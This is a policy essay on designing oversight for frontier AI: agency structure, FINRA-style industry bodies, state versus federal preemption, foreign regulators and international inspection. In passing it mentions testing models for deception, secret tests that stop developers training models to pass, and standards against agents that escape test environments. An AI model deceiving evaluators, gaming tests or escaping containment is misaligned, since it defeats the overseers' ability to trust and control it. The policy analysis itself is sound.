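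That last safeguard lets the minority block an order the president wants to use against a company, but it doesn't stop the president from shielding one. The president could fire both minority members, leaving three commissioners, too few to issue any order. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the chair alone start an emergency order and requiring four votes only to extend it, though the president could still tell the chair not to act.

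Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but pointed out that Congress had also given these agencies powers to make rules and decide disputes, which presidents can now effectively control. He doubted that Congress could easily take the powers back, since a president would probably veto the attempt and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in each house to override him. Anyone who supports a strong AI commission must therefore be willing to trust future presidents with its powers. This is a reason for Congress to give the commission narrow powers at first, or to make the broadest ones expire unless Congress renews them.

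### An office inside a department

Since the ruling, a commission has had less of an advantage over a department office, because the president can fire the leaders of both. An office is simpler to create and can make decisions faster. It also makes responsibility clearer, since voters know that its decisions are the administration's own.

The FRONTIER Act has taken this approach from the start, but its sponsors have changed who would run the office. The June draft would have formally established CAISI in the Commerce Department under a director appointed by the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill replaced the director with an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, also appointed by the secretary. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the under secretary would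 have authority over rules, incident reports, registration and the licensing of private verifiers, and would have 180 days to produce the main rules.

The forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* objected that one of the world's most important AI regulators would take office without any confirmation process, although every other under secretary in the Commerce Department needs the Senate's consent. It suggested that this was an accident of naming, because the sponsors had moved the CAISI director's duties to a new position with a grander title. The November revision corrects this by proposing a Commerce Department Office of AI Security whose head the Senate must confirm.

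Senate confirmation brings some scrutiny. Senators can ask nominees about their shares in AI companies or how they would have handled the order against Fable 5, and they can refuse to vote until they get answers. But confirmation can leave an office without a permanent head for months, and it doesn't limit what the president can do afterwards.

CAISI's recent history shows how unstable such an office can be. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*. The administration had replaced its first choice because that candidate had once worked for Anthropic. CAISI was also thought to have lost influence in a struggle between agencies over AI policy. A statute would make the office harder to abolish but would not stop an administration from rejecting experts because of where they used to work. Most people who can test frontier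 models have worked for a developer, so a regulator that excluded them would have few candidates.

Other legislators have also chosen the Commerce Department. A House Science Committee text from June 2026 would have the secretary set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation within 60 days of enactment. A 2024 Senate bill would have created an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, certain computer chips and rented computing power. The department already has CAISI's testers and the staff who enforce export controls. But its main purpose is to promote American business, so its secretary has a reason to favour releasing models quickly.

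The Energy Department, which Hawley and Blumenthal prefer, has more suitable laboratories and more staff with clearances. But it has its own conflict of interest because its laboratories develop and use advanced AI. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, since it both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress abolished it and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If Congress chooses the Energy Department, it could let the department's laboratories do the testing and give the decisions to someone else.

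An intelligence agency such as the NSA, which would do the testing under Senator Warner's July bill, can compare a model's hacking ability with the secret methods of foreign governments. But when the NSA learns of a software flaw, it can report the flaw for repair or keep it for spying, and a model that finds thousands of flaws would make the conflict between those aims much more serious. The agency would also find it hard to publish the reasons for its decisions, and a developer may struggle to persuade foreign customers that a model is safe after an American intelligence agency has had a copy.

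### How FINRA gets its power

Supporters of an industry-funded body usually have in mind the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that oversees American brokers and is funded by its members' fees. It writes and enforces rules, watches the markets for manipulation, licenses professionals and resolves disputes (Constellation Research, *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?*, 2026).

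FINRA's power comes from a 1938 statute that allowed brokers to form associations that police their members under the SEC's supervision. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The SEC reviews FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can overturn its penalties. A broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court.

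More of FINRA's governors must come from outside the industry than from inside it. FINRA is not a government agency, so it can pay market salaries. The main federal pay scale stops below $200,000 a year, and a senior researcher at a frontier developer can earn several times that. This freedom to pay more is the best practical argument for copying FINRA, since a regulator that can't hire competent testers will fail whatever its legal form.

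FINRA's record with difficult firms is less encouraging. Kahn reports an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA labelled no high-risk brokers as "restricted" in the first year it could do so, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. SLCG advises lawyers in securities disputes, so it has some interest in finding fault, but others can check the public records it used. A former FINRA enforcement chief has also said that some large firms find paying its fines cheaper than complying.

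Courts limit how much power a private body can have. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law behind a private horse racing authority because the FTC had too little control over the authority's rules. Congress responded within weeks by letting the FTC change those rules. In 2024 another appeals court ruled that FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision. A private AI regulator might therefore have to wait for a public agency to agree before keeping a model off the market.

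The government could control the body more closely by choosing its board, but judges might then treat it as part of the government, as they did with the board that oversees company auditors, whose members the SEC appoints. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down part of the job protection Congress had given those members. A private body would thus have real independence from the president mainly while it gives advice and runs tests. Once it can bind companies, a public agency has to supervise it, and the president can probably fire that agency's leaders. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the June ruling would upset the SEC's structure too, according to the ABA Journal.

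### The Hassabis plan

Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and industry would provide most of its funding. SiliconANGLE reported in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026) that Hassabis hoped to launch it by the end of the year and had discussed it with the White House, European officials and rival companies.

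The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough would count as a frontier model, whether American or foreign, open or closed. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. The body would test for dangerous skills in hacking and biology and for signs of deception, with help from the national laboratories on security questions. It would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter, and eventually write secret ones so that developers could not train their models to pass. Once the process had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

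The final stage is approval before release, with a private body in charge of the test. Microsoft's chief executive quickly endorsed the plan, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, who had generally opposed anything like licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation. Developers may prefer the plan because they would help to write the tests and could predict what the reviewers would ask. By contrast, officials had just shut down Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6 on terms that nobody outside the government knew.

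Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei favours a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the agency's first day. The disagreement over whether to start with that power is partly about testing. If today's tests are unreliable, a voluntary trial period lets testers find the errors before a mistake can keep a good model off the market. But a developer with a dangerous model could stay out during that period. If six companies paid equal shares and one left, the body would also lose a sixth of its budget.

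Hassabis did not say who would decide that the tests were ready, or by when. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, whom Kahn quotes, understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted independent audits and a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Congress could provide that roadmap by making review compulsory after, say, two years unless the supervising agency published evidence that the tests did not work. Companies that wanted more time would then have to show why they needed it.

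Two other gaps would remain. The review begins only when a company plans a release, so it would miss models used only internally, although Hassabis would encourage companies to maintain strong security and vet key staff. The plan also says the body could coordinate a slowdown in development, but competitors who agree to slow down could be accused of breaking antitrust law. The Supreme Court ruled in 1975 that the SEC's supervision shielded stock exchanges from an antitrust suit over fixed commissions, but an AI body would probably need explicit protection from Congress.

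### From the Treasury proposal to the Clayton task force

The White House was already considering something similar. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg report from July, describes a proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. Under the proposal, an independent regulator would report to the SEC, and Wall Street and Silicon Valley would help set safety standards. Banks wanted protection from AI-assisted hacking, and developers wanted more consistent treatment. It was unclear how the body would raise money, what it would test and what the SEC would do.

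The SEC is an odd choice to supervise this work. It knows how to oversee a private regulator, but its staff are experts in securities, not AI. Its authority over FINRA also comes from securities law, which doesn't require AI developers to join a self-regulatory body. Kahn describes the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit authority to delegate powers to such bodies, but Congress has created similar arrangements for futures traders, under another commission, and for horse racing, and could do the same for AI under whichever agency it chose.

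The administration then drafted and internally circulated an executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for companies with state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order stalled in August. Signing it would not have created a true equivalent of FINRA, because a president can invite companies to form a body and direct agencies to work with it, but only Congress can make membership a condition of doing business.

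*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the FTC. It was to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Fortune, 2026). Its term is 120 days, which would end on 1 February 2027 if it began with the announcement. No report or recommendations from it had come to light by early December.

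Clayton used to chair the SEC, which gave him experience supervising FINRA. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, predicted that Clayton would give the companies behind the White House Accord implicit approval to form their own regulatory organisation. Nguyen expected the task force to then offer voluntary guidance and consider whether the government needed further powers. Two weeks later, however, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) described the task force as concentrating on how to use existing law.

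### Five problems with an industry-funded body

A week after Hassabis published the plan, Nguyen and two colleagues, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, identified five problems with it in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. Tabassi had been NIST's chief AI adviser, and Duffy works on digital policy at the Council. They thought a body like FINRA could be reasonable, but that its success would depend on details nobody had settled.

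The most obvious problem with an industry-funded body is keeping it independent of the companies that fund it, a problem auditors also face. FINRA's majority of public governors helps, but the three warn that such members can drift towards the industry's interests. Defining a public member would be especially hard in AI, because many independent experts own shares in a developer, advise one or expect to work for one. A ban on owning shares in developers, with a waiting period before and after working for one, would exclude some good candidates but be easy to check.

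A frontier AI body would face a national security problem that FINRA has never had. A report on how a model broke into a power grid might be useful to a foreign army, while a broker's accounts seldom are. A body with early access to every leading model would also attract spies. If intelligence agencies controlled it too closely, it could become a branch of those agencies that lacks their legal safeguards. If it avoided classified work, it might miss dangers that an adversary would find first. Testing at the national laboratories, as Hassabis suggests, would help because staff with security clearances could do the sensitive work there and give the body only a summary.

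Even a competent body may lack legitimacy. Officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo may not accept safety standards from an organisation that American companies fund. The American public may not trust it either if it tests for hacking and biological weapons but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen later suggested adding members from public interest groups and from industries that use AI, such as health care, and giving the UK AI Security Institute and other allies a forum. These members and allies would have little influence without some power, such as a right to have the body publish their objections.

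Industry money can pay for good staff, but it can't guarantee them access to the models. Companies now decide which outsiders may examine each model, and often make them sign confidentiality agreements. Even a body with an independent board can't correct this if a company can refuse to hand over the model, so access can be guaranteed only by a law or a binding contract.

There is no settled science of measuring how dangerous a frontier model is. Benchmarks become too easy, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate soon goes out of date if the developer keeps changing the model. Better governance can stop companies from hiding these problems, but it won't solve them.

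Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy propose dividing the work into three functions, with separate organisations and budgets. One group would write the safety specifications, which define what counts as "safe" or "tested", without money from AI companies. The industry would pay for shared testing tools, perhaps through the engineering consortium MLCommons. Evaluation, the third function, would be separate from both.

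The division deals with the most dangerous form of industry influence. Companies have little chance to change the results if they pay only for a computer cluster on which everyone runs the same tests, but if they pay the people who decide what score is acceptable, they can get the standard relaxed without anyone falsifying a test. However, Congress or a charity would have to fund the specifications, and either could lose interest. A compulsory fee set by Congress, like the NRC's, would be steadier, although the three might still object to where the money came from.

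A separate body can't secure access or keep out spies by itself, so it needs a public authority alongside it. The most defensible arrangement is probably a public office combined with a separate testing body. The office would set the standard and hold any power to stop a model, subject to quick review by a court. The testing body could pay market salaries from compulsory fees and publish its results without the office's permission. The president could still fire the head of the office, but would find it harder to conceal the test results.

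### Licensed private regulators

The law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed replacing the single industry body with several competing ones. In their "regulatory markets", a government decides what results it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company must hire one of these regulators. The regulators develop their own rules and technology, and the government can revoke the licence of any that fails to achieve the required results.

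Unlike auditors, these firms would also write the detailed requirements and penalise violations. For example, an auditor might report that a developer deletes its agents' logs after a week, contrary to its own safety plan. A private regulator could require the developer to keep them for a year, regardless of the plan, and fine it for refusing.

The FRONTIER Act's independent verification organisations fall between the two. They judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough but cannot order the developer to change anything.

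Competition among private regulators could produce better tests and faster rules than a single agency would. A regulator with a cheaper way to detect misbehaving agents would attract clients, and the government would not have to understand every technique itself. But giving private firms binding powers would raise the same constitutional questions as FINRA does, and a public agency would need authority to overrule the firms.

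The harder problem is judging the results. To reduce car accidents, the government could count them every year and drop the worst regulators, but catastrophes are too rare for that. Suppose the government will accept at most a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator lets the risk rise to 5 per cent. Its clients would still have about a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, so the government would probably see a perfect record and renew the regulator's licence. It would have to judge the firms by near misses and repeated tests instead, so it would need skilled testers of its own.

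## State, national and international regulators

A model trained in California can break into a health portal in Australia, so no level of government can deal with frontier AI alone. American states can pass laws quickly and try different approaches. A national government has specialist staff, classified information and control over one large market. Only an international arrangement can bind developers in rival countries. Governments can divide the work between these levels, and much of the argument in Congress in 2026 was about how much to leave to the states.

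### What the states have tried

In 2024 California came close to creating its own frontier AI regulator. Early versions of SB 1047 would have set up a Frontier Model Division. Developers would have had to send it incident reports and certify their compliance with the law every year under penalty of perjury. Lawmakers removed the division in August, after Anthropic and others objected to it. The final bill kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, with five members appointed by the governor and four by the leaders of the legislature. The board would have approved the state's rules on audits and on which models the law covered, and the attorney general would have enforced the law in court.

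Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. But he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did not. A year later he signed SB 53, which created neither a board nor a division.

New York is setting up an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, to administer the RAISE Act. The office will keep the register of developers and publish annual reports, and it can charge large developers for its costs. The department can write rules, a power that California's emergency agency lacks under SB 53.

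Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, writes in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a cursory safety framework, much thinner than its competitors', and that California has no realistic way to demand a better one. New York might be able to, but Bullock doubts that a state's financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as the US Commerce Department could.

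The department has some relevant experience. In 2017 it wrote cybersecurity rules for every bank and insurer licensed in New York, wherever the company was based. Many other states later copied parts of those rules for insurers.

The Constitution limits how far one state can regulate business in the others. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs raised in cramped pens, although nearly all the farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, New York could probably set safety conditions for models that companies sell to New Yorkers. It would have a weaker case for regulating a research model that a California company uses only internally.

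A strict state rule can affect the whole country, because a developer will usually adopt one procedure for all its models instead of a separate one for each state. One state's legislature can therefore set policy for people in other states, who can't vote for its members.

The states' most demanding bills have failed, and the more modest ones that became law mirror what companies were already doing, according to CSIS. So far, the states have learned which duties legislators will pass and most developers will tolerate, but little about whether stronger powers would work. If Congress allows them to begin, Illinois's audits could provide the first real evidence.

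### The case for one national rule

President Trump called in November 2025 for a single national AI standard instead of 50 state ones, according to Jung (2026) in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*. In December he ordered the White House science office to recommend a law that would override state laws that conflict with his AI policy. The White House released a draft framework in March, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. A president cannot override state law by executive order, so Congress would have to pass the law, and Jung thinks this will need support from both parties.

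The usual argument for a single national rule is that differing state rules are costly. Londoño (2026), writing for the Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework has to be a unifying, preemptive statute because other digital technologies have shown that a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Rep. Jay Obernolte's office also presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to prevent a patchwork. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, says contradictory state laws could force a company to build separate products or leave a state.

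The patchwork of state laws on frontier safety is still small. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws, and a developer can usually meet all three deadlines for incident reports by following the shortest. Compliance would cost much more if 20 states demanded 20 different audits, or if one state made a company publish test results that another required it to keep secret. Preventing either situation is a fair reason for a national rule, but neither has happened yet.

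Bullock's argument about capacity is stronger. AI could become a very serious national security problem within a few years. If it does, only the federal government will have the resources and constitutional authority to respond. It can't build the necessary expertise in a few months, so it should start now. States have less capacity. Illinois law, for example, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but hardly any exist for frontier AI, and the law gives no agency explicit authority to write them. State testers would also have no right to the classified information about weapons and hacking that the most sensitive tests require.

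Greater capacity is useful only if federal officials want to use it. Bullock concedes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. If the Commerce Department neglected the job after Congress overrode the state laws, nobody else could enforce similar rules.

### What Congress would take from the states

Federal law can set a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more, or a floor, which lets them. The table compares the main proposals.

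| Proposal | State laws it would override | For how long | What states could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Most laws that restrict AI | 10 years, later cut to 5 | Pass laws that make AI easier to develop or use |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws that specifically regulate the development of a model | 3 years | Regulate what happens after deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developers' duties on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk | Permanently | Protect children, regulate businesses that use AI, set rules for government purchases |
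| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 revision | None that are stricter than the federal rules | No freeze | Keep stricter laws |

The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democratic partner before persuading Trahan to join him. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that early critics of their draft included a safety group that thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

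The scope of the draft's three-year freeze depended on its definition of "development", which covered everything a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training goals, training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. Bullock would have considered the freeze a very reasonable compromise if it had clearly applied only to the three state frontier laws, because stronger federal rules would have replaced them.

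Bullock expected courts to apply the freeze more widely, by looking at a state law's effects as well as its wording. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling meat from certain pigs because the ban in effect told slaughterhouses how to operate, which federal law barred states from doing. Similarly, a state law on how companies offer chatbots to children might count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the freeze would almost certainly block Texas's ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, although that ban is unrelated to catastrophic risk.

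Bullock judged the draft the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but "net-negative as written", mainly because of the laws it would stop states from passing in 2027, 2028 and 2029. As models become more dangerous, legislators may accept rules that were politically impossible in 2026. States have also passed AI laws far more easily than Congress has, so the country might be left with the rules of 2026 for much longer than three years. This assumes that Congress would not strengthen its own law in the meantime, a plausible assumption given its record. King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze.

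Bullock (2025) argues in *AI Federalism* that nobody can settle the division of power between the states and the federal government all at once, and would prefer Congress to override state laws one issue at a time.

The FRONTIER Act came closer to that. The version that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published as *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in the areas listed in the table. General laws, such as those on negligence, would still apply. State attorneys general could request developers' incident reports and sue for the federal penalties, but their lawsuits would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violation. According to King, Bullock called this version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

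The summary from the Office of Representative Trahan lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets, although the word "new" could be read to spare laws already in force. The part on audits also covers any requirement for a developer to get outside approval before it trains or releases a model, if the requirement concerns catastrophic risk. The bill would therefore probably prevent a state from licensing frontier models, although it creates no federal licence.

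Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the clause would take effect immediately and never expire, while the market for federal verifiers would take years to develop. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the Commerce Department licensed the first verifier a year later, the largest developers would have until 1 January 2029 to hire one. Meanwhile, the clause would stop Illinois from beginning its own audits in 2028. The bill's simpler compliance audits might fill part of the gap. Congress could close it by keeping state laws in force until their replacements are ready, as AVERI suggests.

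The November 2026 revision instead leaves stricter state laws in force. If Illinois required a more thorough audit than federal law did, developers would have to comply. States could continue to experiment, and their laws would provide some protection if the Commerce Department did little. But the revision gives up most of the uniformity that the White House and industry want, so it may lose the support of people who would accept regulation only in exchange for a single national rule.

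Senate negotiators have considered a different exchange. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. States would lose more power than under the FRONTIER Act, but the federal government would gain a much stronger power to regulate. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, has said that a federal standard must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws".

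Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is not involved in negotiating Republican leader John Thune's AI bill, according to Roll Call. She published a separate framework on 7 October. Under it, NIST would write enforceable standards for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and agents that escape from test environments, with specialised standards for open-source models. Government and independent experts would test models continuously. According to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026), no developer should release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets the standards.

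The proposal would in effect require an auditor's approval before a model is released. It would also give binding force to the work of NIST, whose AI framework is voluntary. An aide told Roll Call that the means of enforcement were undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties. The proposal has no legislative text, so states cannot yet tell which of their laws would survive.

### Europe, Britain and China

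The European Union already has a regulator with most of the powers that Congress is debating. The table compares it with the arrangements in Britain and China.

| Power | EU AI Office | United Kingdom | Cyberspace Administration of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes, about any general-purpose model on the EU market | No general power over frontier developers | Yes, including details of training data and algorithms |
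| Test a model | Yes, itself or through independent experts | Only if the developer agrees | Yes, before a public launch |
| Stop a model | Yes, by having it restricted, withdrawn or recalled | No power designed for frontier models | Yes, by refusing registration or suspending the service |
| Main limit | Mostly misses models that companies use only internally | Depends on cooperation | Concentrates on content |

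The AI Office is part of the European Commission, which takes the formal decisions. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them with fines until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, but not the 2026 enforcement date for general-purpose models.

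Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed, or will cross, the 10^25 threshold, but they do not need its approval before release. If the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can examine the model, with access to the source code if necessary, and then require the developer to reduce the risk. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic no comparable procedure when it shut down Fable 5.

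It is too early to judge how well these powers work. Fines are likely to take a long time, because the Commission must first gather evidence and hear the developer's defence. In January 2026, before the new powers applied, the Commission opened an investigation under the EU's law on online platforms into the use of xAI's Grok on the social network X.

The EU's influence depends on how much companies want to sell there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that dislikes a decision can delay a product in Europe, as Meta and Apple have done with AI features. Europeans would then go without the product but could still suffer a cyberattack that someone elsewhere carried out with it.

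Britain has one of the world's best testing bodies but no frontier AI law for it to enforce. The Labour Party promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but the government has put off its bill more than once. A bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would create an AI authority, though such bills rarely pass without the government's support. The media regulator, Ofcom, can fine online platforms up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, and it opened an investigation into X over Grok's sexualised images in January 2026. Those powers concern illegal content, so they would do little against a model that can break into computer networks.

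China has a form of approval before release. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion. The company submits information about its training data and its test results, and officials put their own questions to the model. Under China's 2024 technical standard, a company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The authorities had registered 346 services by March 2025.

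These numbers show that a government can review hundreds of AI services without stopping their development. They provide little evidence about whether such a review prevents catastrophes, because the tests mainly cover political content, discrimination and other unlawful answers. A Chinese government framework from 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is voluntary. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in mainland China.

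### Three designs for an international body

A country that restrains its own developers may fall behind a rival that does not. An international agreement could remove that fear, but only if each country can check that the others are keeping their promises. The main proposals differ on what to check.

| Design | What it would verify | Who would have to join | Why a state might refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
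| Nuclear-style inspection | Chips, data centres and large training runs | At least the United States and China | Inspectors could learn military and commercial secrets |
| Certification of countries | Whether a national regulator enforces agreed standards | Enough large economies to make exclusion costly | Outsiders would judge its laws, and failure could cost it trade |
| Research or standards body | Scientific claims and test methods | Any country that wants to | Rivals might use the body to influence the rules |

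The inspection model comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material. Inspectors then count it, take samples, install cameras and put seals on equipment. If a country cheats, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council. Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar agency for superintelligence in 2023. Altman told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that the world might need something like the IAEA for AI.

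Inspectors could start with chips, because large training runs need so many of them. Suppose they want to detect any secret run of 10^26 operations that lasts 100 days. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so the run would need about 29,000 chips. A hidden site with 1,000 chips would need almost eight years to do the same work, so inspectors could safely ignore it.

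This would become harder as training methods improved. If the computation needed to reach the same capability fell by two-thirds each year, about 1,100 chips would be enough after three years. The IAEA has a much easier task with plutonium. For decades it has used the same figure, 8 kilograms, as roughly the amount a country would need for a first bomb. AI inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use of the same chips, ideally without seeing the model weights.

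The IAEA's record is mixed. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors visited the sites Iraq had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Members later agreed on stronger inspection rights, but countries can refuse them. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty soon afterwards. The treaty also lets five countries, including the United States and China, keep their nuclear weapons. A similar exemption for the leading AI powers would defeat the purpose of an international AI regulator, since those two countries train most frontier models.

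*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, instead proposed certifying countries. An international organisation would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforced them, but would not inspect companies itself. Members would ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. Aviation works similarly. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, and the United States can bar airlines from adding American routes if their home country's oversight is poor.

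This design protects secrets better, because national inspectors do the sensitive work. It would also discourage developers from moving to countries with weak rules. But it covers only civilian AI, and its penalties would be hard to use against the countries that matter most, because few governments could realistically ban every American or Chinese product made with AI. The United States might also fail to qualify, since no federal statute requires developers to test their models.

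A research or standards body requires much less of its members. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over US objections. The panel assesses evidence but cannot inspect anyone. A network of national AI testing institutes works on shared methods. It includes the institutes of the United States and Britain but not China's. In 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, to be based in Shanghai. These bodies could help governments agree on which test results are dangerous, but a country could take part in all of them and still ignore a dangerous result.

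The American government has shown little interest in anything stronger. At the New Delhi summit Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Proposals in Congress mostly involve working with allies. The Great American AI Act draft would have directed NIST and the Energy Department to form coalitions with friendly governments on research and technical standards, and Cantwell's framework calls for American-led cooperation on common safety standards.

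Allies could share test results and warn one another about incidents, which would have helped Australia after the Medicare breach. They could not slow a race with China unless China also agreed to limits. Under such an agreement, each government would need inspectors with a legal right to enter its own developers' laboratories and data centres, and the United States does not yet have any inspectors with that right.

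## Capture by industry and control by politicians

Both developers and the politicians in office would want to influence inspectors who had a right to enter developers' laboratories. Influence by the developers can lead to regulatory capture. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as occurring when industry's influence on policymakers brings about a policy that harms the public interest. This definition excludes bad rules that officials wrote without industry's influence, as well as good rules that a company successfully argued for.

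In 1971 the economist George Stigler described established companies that welcome strict rules because the rules keep out new competitors. Later scholars extended the idea to companies that get rules weakened or left unenforced. Public debate about AI is mostly about the first kind of capture, although the second may be the greater risk.

### How companies gain influence

Companies can gain influence by writing the rules, because legislators usually build on existing practice. SB 53, for example, requires safety frameworks, which the leading developers were already publishing.

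Companies can also hire government officials, and their own staff can become officials. An interviewee told Wei and colleagues that a top aide to Senator Chuck Schumer had left to become a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum.

Control of information may matter most in a new field. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, who mostly work for the dominant companies. Those companies can shape what policymakers know without lying, by choosing which test results to share.

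Finally, companies can fund the regulator, as brokers fund FINRA.

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 to find out which routes AI companies were using. They spoke to experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The table shows the routes the experts raised most often.

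| Route | What it means | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding research and giving academics access to computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about models | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
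| Media capture | Sponsored content, joint events and friendly coverage | 7 |

These numbers count the conversations that covered each route and do not measure how well it worked. The researchers also showed interviewees a list of routes, which may have prompted some answers. Most interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, and most worried that rules would be weak or absent. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of them thought developers were not trying to do this because they had yet to turn their models into successful businesses, a reason that no longer applies.

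Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), are much more pessimistic and call capture an emergency. They identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. But they count a company's disputed reading of privacy or copyright law as a mechanism, whether or not it changed any policy. The study maps tactics, and they state that it does not measure how much capture has occurred.

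Groups outside the AI industry also have a motive to capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who might try to use a central regulator to protect themselves. A bar association, for example, could ask the regulator to stop models from giving legal advice and call the request a safety measure.

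### Lobbying and election money

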